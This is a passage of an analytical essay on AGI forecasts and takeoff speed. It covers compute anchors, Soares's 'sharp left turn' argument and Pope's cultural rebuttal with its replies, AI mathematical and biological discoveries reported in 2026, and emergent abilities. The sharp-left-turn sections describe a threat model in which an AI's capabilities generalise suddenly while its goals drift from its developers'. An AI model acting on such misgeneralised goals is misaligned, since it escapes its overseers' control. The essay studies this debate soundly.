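Crox based the lower requirement on what existing AI could do. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had compared them with human researchers on machine-learning engineering problems. Systems from late 2024 scored about as well as the people when both had roughly four hours. Crox guessed from this result and from interviews with researchers that such systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he found anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In Davidson's model, AI needs 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them, so a system at 2.5% needs about 5.3 more. Crox estimated the effective compute of the 2024 systems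 at 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of Davidson's 10³⁶.

This approach replaces Cotra's anchors with a measurement of current AI but keeps Davidson's gap, so it still depends slightly on the comparison with chimpanzees. The 2.5% figure is also hard to check, because METR tested a few engineering problems, and doing well on those falls short of automating a fixed share of a researcher's job.

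Many people now forecast 2030, but that date is still untested, and agreement with current opinion is weak evidence for a method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Like Moravec, they left out the compute needed for training. If AGI does arrive in the late 2020s, their cruder method will have given a more accurate date than the method that included training compute.

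### Whether the anchors mattered

Alexander argues that Cotra's choice of anchors made little difference. He says that the highest and lowest cancelled out, and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, was close to the average. His arithmetic is right, since her medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, half an order of magnitude below her overall median of 10³⁵. That difference is about six months of growth at the observed rate.

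He adds that the differences between the horizon anchors hardly register when AI has twelve orders of magnitude to cross. This is harder to accept. The delay from a higher requirement is

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, raising the compute requirement by 5 orders of magnitude delays the forecast date by about 9 years. At 10.7 times a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, the delay is about 5 years. Faster growth makes the requirement less important, but it can still change the date by several years. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 7 orders of magnitude apart, a difference of nearly 7 years at the faster rate.

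A critic of the retrospective replied that estimating the required compute was the hard part, and that Cotra had got it badly wrong. Averaging several guesses helps when each is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but it doesn't correct an error they all share. The critic imagined an economist who gives a 10% chance that the Second Coming reduces output to nothing and a 10% chance that aliens multiply it a hundred-thousandfold. The two extremes might cancel, but they would still give a prime minister reason to doubt the other 80% of the forecast. The critic thought an anchor made up mostly of nematodes was a similar reason to doubt the rest of Cotra's forecast.

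The comparison with the economist is unfair because Cotra used the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound and gave it only a tenth of the weight. The point about shared errors is stronger, because her three horizon anchors all start from the same estimate of the brain's computation. If that estimate is too high, all three anchors are too high, and averaging them will not reveal the error.

But it is too early to call Cotra's anchors badly wrong, because nobody has shown how much compute AGI needs. If effective compute had kept growing 10.7 times a year from GPT-3 onwards, it would reach her requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in just under twelve years, around 2032. Her slow growth rates therefore explain most of the gap between her date and current forecasts. Her anchors could still be wrong by enough to move the date several years in either direction.

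The critic also thought that the reasoning models of 2024 were the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had warned about. These models improve their answers by doing more computation after the user asks a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend and considers it too small to explain Cotra's error. One reader defended Cotra by arguing that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

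### An earlier date and a sudden takeoff

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report approximates takeoff time as the distance AI has to cover divided by its average speed. The data since 2020 concern the speed. Davidson's best guess for the distance is 4 orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7 times a year would cover that in about four years without any help from AI, compared with eleven years at the pace Cotra projected.

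Crox's changes bring full automation about ten years earlier. They shorten the takeoff, measured from when investors recognise AI's potential to full automation, only from about four years to two or three, because Davidson had already assumed that investment and AI research would speed up during that time. Crox expected the most abrupt part to come afterwards, with far more capable systems following AGI in another one or two years.

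The chimpanzee comparison informs Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. That estimate can't be tested with the growth figures, because effective compute could grow by a factor of 10.7 a year whether the gap is one order of magnitude or six. Measuring the gap would require knowing how much compute AI needed at each end of it.

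Yudkowsky had expected an early date because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better. Progress since 2020 makes the first look more likely so far. Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has made effective compute useless as a measure. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI needs a missing algorithm, because progress could look smooth until somebody finds it.

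## Pope's argument that language models already receive human culture

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that smooth progress would end abruptly. He expected some team to train an AI whose abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training, enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its alignment, meaning the match between its goals and what its developers wanted, would not generalise along with its abilities. He called this the sharp left turn.

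Soares supported both halves of the prediction with human evolution. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, so an AI might not need training for its most impressive feats either. Selection also gave apes hunger and sexual desire, which led them to pass on their genes. Humans can understand genetic fitness, but they haven't adopted it as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

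He often heard gradualists reply that somebody would build a slightly worse AI first. He answered that we have only one real example of intelligence developing, and that the arrival of humans caused abrupt changes in the record. A graph of the greatest airspeed, altitude or cargo that any species has managed rises steeply once people start using machines.

Soares's prediction didn't depend on AI rewriting itself. He pointed out that people left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. The human example therefore matters more to his prediction than to forecasts in which AI improves AI. He also argued that AI systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different training tasks, so they tend to fall towards good reasoning, while nothing comparable pulls their goals towards what people want. In his next post, he described the turn as a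 system sliding into this well of capabilities. But the theory doesn't predict how fast the slide would be, so he needed the human example for that.

He also mentioned, without arguing against it, the objection that humans overtook other animals by inventing culture, and that nothing inside our existing culture could overtake us in the same way. The following year Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, published a detailed argument along these lines.

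### Learning that dies with the animal

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts by noting that an animal constantly learns things like where to find food or what to fear, but this learning is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes which genes are common, and the next generation starts learning again from nothing. Humans began keeping some of their learning by teaching it to their successors. In machine-learning terms, each human generation gets better training data than the last.

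Pope estimated how much learning had been lost during evolution. He assumed that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. A brain would then make about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

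The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thought brain updates were probably worth more, but nobody has measured the two in common units. Children also spend much of their time learning things their parents already knew, such as how to walk, which adds nothing to the shared stock of knowledge. The calculation leaves plenty of room for such errors, because on his figures culture would be as slow as the genome only if it preserved about one part in a billion of what people learn.

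In Pope's account, the human leap required no sudden change in the brain. Brains improved steadily, but this made little difference while what each individual learned was lost at death. Once enough of it was passed on, knowledge accumulated at the speed of learning instead of genetic change. Hanson and Vinding had also credited culture, but Pope estimated how much learning was lost and asked whether AI training loses it in the same way. Unlike Christiano's argument, his doesn't depend on which abilities selection favoured.

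### What AI training keeps

Gradient descent, the usual training method, stores what a network learns in its parameters. A company would waste learning as evolution does only if it trained millions of small networks for billions of steps each, deleted them all, slightly changed the design and began again. Companies instead put most of their compute into one large model. Pope therefore thinks AI developers have already made the change that culture brought about for humans.

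Pope gave GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, because extensive tuning at full size wasn't feasible. He doubted that all the tuning used even as much compute as the final training run. Researchers have built systems in which one learning process trains another. One such design used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner process than on the outer one, and a later study got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process's compute. It would be very strange to build a system where that ratio was a billion.

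A model trained on much of the internet receives a great deal of what people have discovered and written down. One reader summarised Pope as believing that AI training is like "already having culture", so AI can't get the boost that humans got from acquiring it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, gives a similar summary in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), in which humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals and language models resemble humans in this respect.

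Pope acknowledged that AI development resembles evolution in one respect, because developers train each new model from scratch. But he argued that reusing earlier training would gain little, since each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used a ninth as much compute as the newest one. If each uses three times as much, they used half as much. Perfect reuse would therefore add between 11% and 50% to the newest model's compute, whereas he estimated that culture gave humans a gain of 100,000 times.

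### What Pope concluded

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism doesn't operate in AI development, then we shouldn't cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. He imagines a car maker called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers may have their own problems with fires, but they can learn almost nothing about those problems from EVO-Inc.

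Pope argued that AI would make a leap for the same reasons as human evolution only if developers did three odd things. They would have to deliberately build an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision.

Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible. AI might speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time AI contributes more than people do. Or AI might collect its own training data, for instance by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. The second route is closer to what culture did, but he expected both to be less abrupt than the human takeoff because neither would preserve nearly as much previously wasted learning. He also expected the gains to be less general. Humans became good at many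 things by widening their stock of knowledge, so he saw no reason for an AI to become suddenly good at everything without equally broad new data.

Pope was also optimistic about the alignment half of Soares's prediction. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better scaling laws and a new optimiser, and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. This was mostly a prediction, which he urged people to test. The advances he listed were fairly modest and made by human researchers, so they provide little evidence about a sudden jump to much more capable systems.

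### Whether an explained leap is still evidence

Pope's essay won a first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted several long replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* in October 2023. He argued that a historical jump is still evidence that jumps happen, even once its cause is explained. Past and present cases nearly always differ in their causes, so Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Mowshowitz would even count EVO-Inc as evidence, because if a company that fitted landmines as hubcaps had dominated the car market, he would trust other car makers less.

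He then imagined a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, abilities improved steadily, and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. Anyone who learned that this had happened would worry less about a sharp left turn. But if that history would have been evidence against a sharp left turn, the real history must be evidence for one.

Pope replied that Soares's argument works if the human leap was almost certain given a general tendency for optimisation to produce sharp left turns, and almost impossible without one. Pope thought the leap was almost certain either way, because culture made so much more learning available. In that case, the leap can't be used to tell whether the tendency exists. This is the extreme case of Christiano's bound on how much the leap can prove.

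He called Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, and said that it would break almost all of his models of how optimisation produces abilities.

Both arguments can be sound. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that such a general tendency exists, and that humans were certain to leap if it does and 98% likely to leap if it doesn't. Seeing no leap would have cut the 50% to zero, but seeing the leap raises it only to 50.5%. Mowshowitz's alternative history shows that the leap is evidence for the tendency, but the strength of that evidence depends on how sure we are that culture alone would have produced the leap.

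In the discussion, Mowshowitz agreed that if the leap was sufficiently certain, people should talk about the mechanisms that made it certain instead of citing the leap itself. He thought people cited evolution because most readers wouldn't find those mechanisms obvious without an example. He still didn't see why the parallel had to be so close, or why it mattered that culture had released nine orders of magnitude of optimisation. Pope thought the human change was so abrupt because culture had released that much, so a process with much less optimisation to release should produce a much smaller jump.

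Mowshowitz and Pope also disagreed about the two routes to fast takeoff. Mowshowitz compared AI that improves AI to humans working out how to train other humans, and AI that looks for new data to parents creating lessons for their children. If AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies, he expected research to go orders of magnitude faster. Superintelligence might then take years, compared with decades for the information age and centuries for the industrial age, and he considered that sharp enough. Pope answered that a sharp left turn is more than a fast takeoff, because it combines a sudden gain in generality with a failure of alignment.

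Pope and Mowshowitz disagree partly about terminology. If the only question is how long takeoff will last, Pope has conceded the possibility that worries Mowshowitz. But he bases this concession on AI research and data collection, which people can study directly, so the forecast doesn't rely on the comparison with human evolution.

### Kulveit's doubts about the biology

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher in Prague, disputed Pope's first condition, arguing that we don't understand how humans made the leap. He argued that many species pass on what one generation acquires. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind.

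Kulveit's main example was the mirror neuron, which fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform the same action. About 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. Monkeys therefore seem well equipped to copy each other, and Kulveit found it suspicious that they had never gained the enormous advantage Pope thought was available from doing so.

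Other readers thought these examples were much weaker than human culture. A young beaver may inherit a dam without inheriting any knowledge of how to build one, and copying a movement doesn't teach an animal why it works. One reader argued that without symbolic language, none of Kulveit's channels carries much general knowledge. Kulveit replied that this helped his case, because language is the kind of innovation that can appear suddenly. He compared language to a modem plugged into an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more information.

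Pope's own answer was that the animals' channels were already full. If parents can pass on only a fixed amount, each generation starts a little ahead of where its genes alone would put it, but the lead never grows. In humans the lead grew because people kept adding to what they passed on. Another reader gave Neanderthal stone tools as an example of a full channel, claiming that they hadn't advanced in half a million years. That is an exaggeration, since Neanderthals developed new ways of shaping stone and made glue from birch bark, but their technology did change very slowly by later standards.

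Kulveit doubted that the channels were full and thought it more likely that passing on extra knowledge was not worthwhile for animals. This explanation resembles Ngo's usefulness threshold, which would favour a fast takeoff.

Kulveit suggested that culture was a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once and much faster than the first. In his account, it began when ideas started to spread faster than they died out, and it found fire, language and trade. To show how suddenly this might have happened, he imagined a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises an ancestor's fitness by 50%. Animals in that world could pass on 128 bits for millions of years without having the right ones, so measuring how much they could transmit would not have predicted the change.

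The differences between living species may not show what gave rise to human culture either. Human children absorb knowledge far better than young chimpanzees do, but humans have had something like ten thousand generations to adapt genetically to culture. Their talent for learning could be a result of culture rather than its cause. Kulveit compared the mistake of treating it as the cause to looking at modern chihuahuas and concluding that their ancestors must have been unusually harmless. The toddlers' advantage over apes on Herrmann's social tasks could also be a result of culture.

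The timing of human progress is also hard to explain on Pope's account. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, when it arose independently in several places. If culture advanced 100,000 times faster than the genome from the start, it is odd that it produced so little for so long. Perhaps early humans preserved a far smaller share of what they learned, or their numbers had to grow first. One reader thought that human brains kept changing internally during that time, in ways that fossil skulls don't show. Another said that humans had taken two sharp left turns, and that Pope had explained only the first.

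Pope eventually said that the human leap required the reserve of wasted learning but also depended on other conditions, such as living on land and paying attention to other members of the species. Since he saw no comparable reserve in AI training, he still thought that human history provided little evidence for a leap in AI. Kulveit objected that the claim had become so general that the energy stored in wood might count as a reserve. The objection was reasonable, because nobody can check that AI lacks every possible kind of untapped resource. The original essay had made a narrower claim, comparing two learning processes and putting a number on the difference.

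Like Pope, Kulveit was sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden jumps. His criticism leaves a jump in AI possible but does not make the human case good evidence for one.

### Lessons lost at the end of a session

Kulveit also thought that AI was still wasting learning. If someone explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new conversation, the explanation is lost, much as what the animals in Pope's argument learn is lost when they die.

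Byrnes made the point more generally in January 2025. People who realise they were wrong can permanently change their beliefs, and scientific communities remove mistakes from their textbooks. He argued that the public AI models of the time could build on their own work only when developers retrained them or within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

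Measured by computation, the lost sessions are a much smaller reserve than the one Pope attributed to evolution. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so a model must process about three times as many tokens in use as in training before the two amounts of computation match. For the computation in use to be a billion times greater, the model would have to process about three billion times its training text. But computation is a poor measure of what gets lost, since most conversations contain nothing worth keeping and a few might contain a discovery.

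Developers can also keep some of what a model works out while running. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader argued that it is usually fairly easy to train the model on such results. The model can also save notes and read them later, as chatbots with a memory feature do. These notes enter the model's context window but don't change its parameters. Byrnes doubted that this was an adequate substitute for updating the parameters. As an analogy, he said he believed that nothing a person could see or hear in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch.

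Models can also pass on what they learn to later models by writing text for them to train on. Pope listed several early methods like this and thought they resembled human culture more closely than AI research did. He was also more nervous about them, because repeated training on AI output might lead models away from human values. One of Kulveit's readers suggested that AIs might eventually find a more efficient code than human language for sharing what they have learned, and expected a sharp left turn if they did. Nobody has estimated how large the gain from such a code would be.

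Another reader accepted that models already have human culture but thought this could make a leap in AI capability bigger. A child who is slightly more curious than a classmate reads more books, then better ones, and the small difference at age ten becomes enormous by the end of university. Similarly, an AI might come to understand enough to direct its own learning, and everything it had read would suddenly become more useful. The reader called this a "culture overhang". This is a serious problem for Pope's argument, because a model can receive all of human culture and still use it poorly. Someone else replied that many people understand scientific reasoning and try to use it, yet brilliant people still far outperform them in fields such as pure mathematics, so grasping the scientific method may not be the threshold that matters.

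Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and proposed a different comparison. He imagined a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago, with roughly the brains they have now, and came back today. She would be astonished by what they had done without any redesign, and he expected her to be even more astonished after another 100,000 years. This comparison is better than the one with chimpanzees because the brain stays the same throughout. It suggests that humans did more than switch once from having no culture to having some. It doesn't show that an AI would change suddenly, though, because humans changed slowly for most of that time. Byrnes thought AI would probably make the transition more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

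In his view, knowledge grows when people produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thought Pope had explained only the sharing. Pope did discuss selection in the comments, where he wrote that an AI can teach itself in any field where it is better at judging its own work than at producing it.

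## Whether models trained on human culture can go beyond it

If Pope is right that language models already receive human culture, acquiring it won't give them a further leap in ability. Their progress might also slow once they have absorbed it. A model that learns by predicting human text can keep improving while there is text it hasn't mastered, but after that it needs something else to learn from.

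### Models as print and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, made the academic case for doubt in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025). They compared large models to print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and thought it a basic mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making.

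A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which other people can use without understanding how the goods are made. On this view, a language model does something similar with text, so somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), the statistician among the four, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

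Unlike prices or libraries, people can also perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and choose new goals. Without people who do this, there would be nothing worth passing on. Farrell and colleagues therefore denied that more data and computing power would turn large models into agents. They saw no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't have these abilities one day, but they thought existing attempts, such as those in robotics, were very far from succeeding.

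Training a model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations in exchange for better performance in common ones. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that such models are therefore weak on anything genuinely new, and may give no sign that a problem is beyond their ability.

AI is still important on this view, since print and markets helped to transform the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But the view suggests a long social upheaval rather than machines that surpass their makers. Farrell and colleagues didn't quite say that AI won't get far beyond human culture, though that is the obvious inference. They thought models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see, and that this might speed up science.

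### Teapots and blickets

Gopnik had already tested the difference between passing on knowledge and creating it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave the same questions to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. One question was whether to use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The right answer was the teapot, though people usually associate a ruler with a compass. In the imitation version, participants only had to say which object went best with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

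| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing among three objects would give 33%, so text-davinci-003 did far worse than chance on innovation. It was presumably choosing the familiar associate, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 scored 76%. The gap between GPT-4 and the children is only about nine points, with standard errors of three and four points, so the study doesn't clearly separate them, though it separates GPT-4 from the adults much more clearly.

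*Imitation versus Innovation* reached a weaker conclusion as the models improved. The preprint from May 2023 had no results for GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable" than people at innovation. The version published that October described them as "less capable".

The same group also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Because the machine and the word "blicket" are invented, nobody can rely on what they have read or heard. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the blocks. When the researchers described the children's trials in words to models such as GPT and Google's LaMDA, the models struggled to say which blocks were blickets. The comparison was not quite equal, though, because the models couldn't run experiments of their own.

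In 2023 these results gave some support to the idea of a ceiling. They are now out of date, because the models are several generations old and the best of them had nearly caught up with the children on the tool task. Yiu and colleagues also made an important exception for reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and adjusts to the result. They counted such systems among those that seek the truth about the world. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of how they train language models.

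### Learning from a checker

Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning in which people rate a model's answers, so the model still learns from human judgement. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often grade the answers instead.

Suppose a model has to find four whole numbers for which every possible selection adds up to a different total. The textbook answer is 1, 2, 4 and 8, whose sixteen selections give the totals 0 to 15. If the largest number must be less than 8, the model might try 2, 4, 5 and 7, which fails because 2 + 5 = 7. If it tries 3, 5, 6 and 7, a short program adds up all sixteen selections, finds no repeated totals and accepts the answer. Mathematicians already know this set, but the program would accept it even if nobody had ever written it down.

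Training then makes successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, the model makes many attempts, each scores 1 or 0, and the update is

change in parameters ∝ Σ (r − r̄) × ∇ log p

where r is an attempt's score, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ log p is the direction that makes that attempt more likely. If 2 attempts out of 100 pass, the average is 0.02. Each success pushes the parameters towards itself with a weight of 0.98, and each failure pushes them away with a weight of 0.02. If every round tripled the odds of success, four rounds would take the model from 2% to about 62%. Over thousands of different problems, the model can pick up habits of searching that carry over to new ones.

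In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human examples. It won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

But a model that always answers 1, 2, 4 and 8 will learn nothing from this problem, because every score is zero and so r − r̄ is zero. To learn from a problem, the model must already solve it occasionally. Developers therefore need problems of graded difficulty, and critics can argue that the method mostly sharpens abilities the model already had.

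Feedback is also sparser when models try to go beyond human culture. A model gets a thousand corrections from a thousand tokens of human text, one for each prediction, but a thousand-token proof is only marked right or wrong as a whole. If only 3% of attempts succeed, that mark carries about 0.2 bits of information on average. Hobbhahn made much the same criticism of natural selection. This is a good reason to expect models to progress more slowly beyond human culture than towards it, unless attempts come to need very little compute.

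### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a fairly clean test because there is no finished answer for a model to copy, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of those papers. This was information retrieval, which fits Shalizi's view of what such models do.

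Within a year that description no longer fitted the best results. Quanta Magazine describes a later AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and says related techniques solved other important problems within days. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help.

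Announcements like these leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures a success rate on 68 open conjectures, selected before any model was tested. Bloom chose the ones that looked hardest and most interesting. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. The model had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

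GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247. The researchers had calculated its spending using another model's lower prices, so each failure actually cost between $545 and $572.

Astra settled three more in further attempts with bigger budgets and different settings, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One was a question Erdős first asked in 1931, about the same kind of numbers as in the example above. He asked whether, if every selection from n numbers has a different total, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is a half for 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 0.44 for 3, 5, 6 and 7. The best construction known for large n had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can fall towards zero, which Erdős had thought impossible.

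The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a clever rearrangement. Defenders of the cultural-technology view could therefore call Astra an unusually good way of recombining what mathematicians had written. Even if they are right, recombination is then enough to answer questions that people failed to answer for decades, which is all a takeoff requires. These results count against a strict ceiling in mathematics, though the 66 failures suggest that, at these prices, progress beyond it was still slow in September.

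By 29 October, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of the solutions came from a large OpenAI release outside the test, so the jump from 5 to 17 doesn't measure the rate of progress.

### What remains of the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. This estimate is rough because OpenAI chose what to publish and hasn't released the problems the model failed to solve.

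The corrections began within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error.

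At the end of November, Infobae put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. That is roughly 156 results if OpenAI counts them by family, so many would hold even if every unchecked proof were wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, though he expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. Lean can't verify that a formal statement captures the question mathematicians were asking. A person still has to check that and decide whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the August results.

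Some of the manuscripts are nearly unreadable, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed a few as AI junk. This will slow down people who want to build on them, but not necessarily later models, which can train on the Lean proofs directly. Adamczewski and Bloom worry that such training would contaminate their test, but it would also let AI discoveries accumulate as human culture does.

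Mathematicians also have to pose good questions, which the benchmark doesn't measure because it supplies the questions. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of OpenAI's questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond on this point.

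### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 examples and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic compared the pattern with CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

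Scientists already knew of the enzyme, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, so the claim is about the pattern beside it. Nobody has shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had been studying the system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the team shared key unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't access them.

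No public evidence shows that Mestre's findings reached the model. If they did, Claude retrieved a human discovery. If they didn't, it independently found in less than a day something that specialists had also noticed, which is impressive but still within what people knew. The case is therefore not evidence that models are limited to human knowledge or that they can go beyond it. It does show how much slower feedback is in biology, because no program can test whether the system edits genes and somebody has to do the experiments.

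In some kinds of work, even an experiment couldn't show which answer is best. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of officials who must weigh goals with no common measure, such as military and civilian needs. Such work has no agreed score for training to raise, so the cultural-technology view is much stronger there than in mathematics. AI research lies in between, since a program can time a faster algorithm but can't easily judge which research question is worth a year's work. If the availability of checkers determines where models can go beyond human culture, AI will pass people in some fields long before others, much as Schneider-Joseph expected when he criticised the comparison with chimpanzees.

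## Whether language models show sudden thresholds

In the strongest version of the hominin analogy, a modest increase in size can push a system over a threshold, as a tripling of brain size supposedly did for our ancestors. Language models are a better test of this claim than fossils, because developers train the same design at many sizes and can give all the models the same tasks.

A sudden rise on a graph can reflect a jump in a model's score, ability or usefulness. When a model is learning to multiply five-digit numbers, its score may jump because the test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Its ability may jump because it stops guessing from similar problems and finds a procedure that works for any numbers. Its usefulness may jump because an accountant can rely on a calculator that is right 99.99% of the time but not on one that is right 90% of the time. The hominin analogy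 is usually about ability, but a jump in usefulness alone could make a takeoff abrupt.

### Abilities that small models lacked

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They gathered published results from several families of models and plotted scores against training compute. In most of the tests, the model saw a few solved examples and then had to answer a new question. Scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose.

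| Task | First model to do clearly better than chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Questions that invite popular misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

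GPT-3 failed the word-meaning task at every size. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was because it reads text in one direction only, and they suggested building a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM later passed with the one-way design and more compute, so at least one failure that seemed to require a different algorithm was due to a lack of scale.

But the thresholds varied between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

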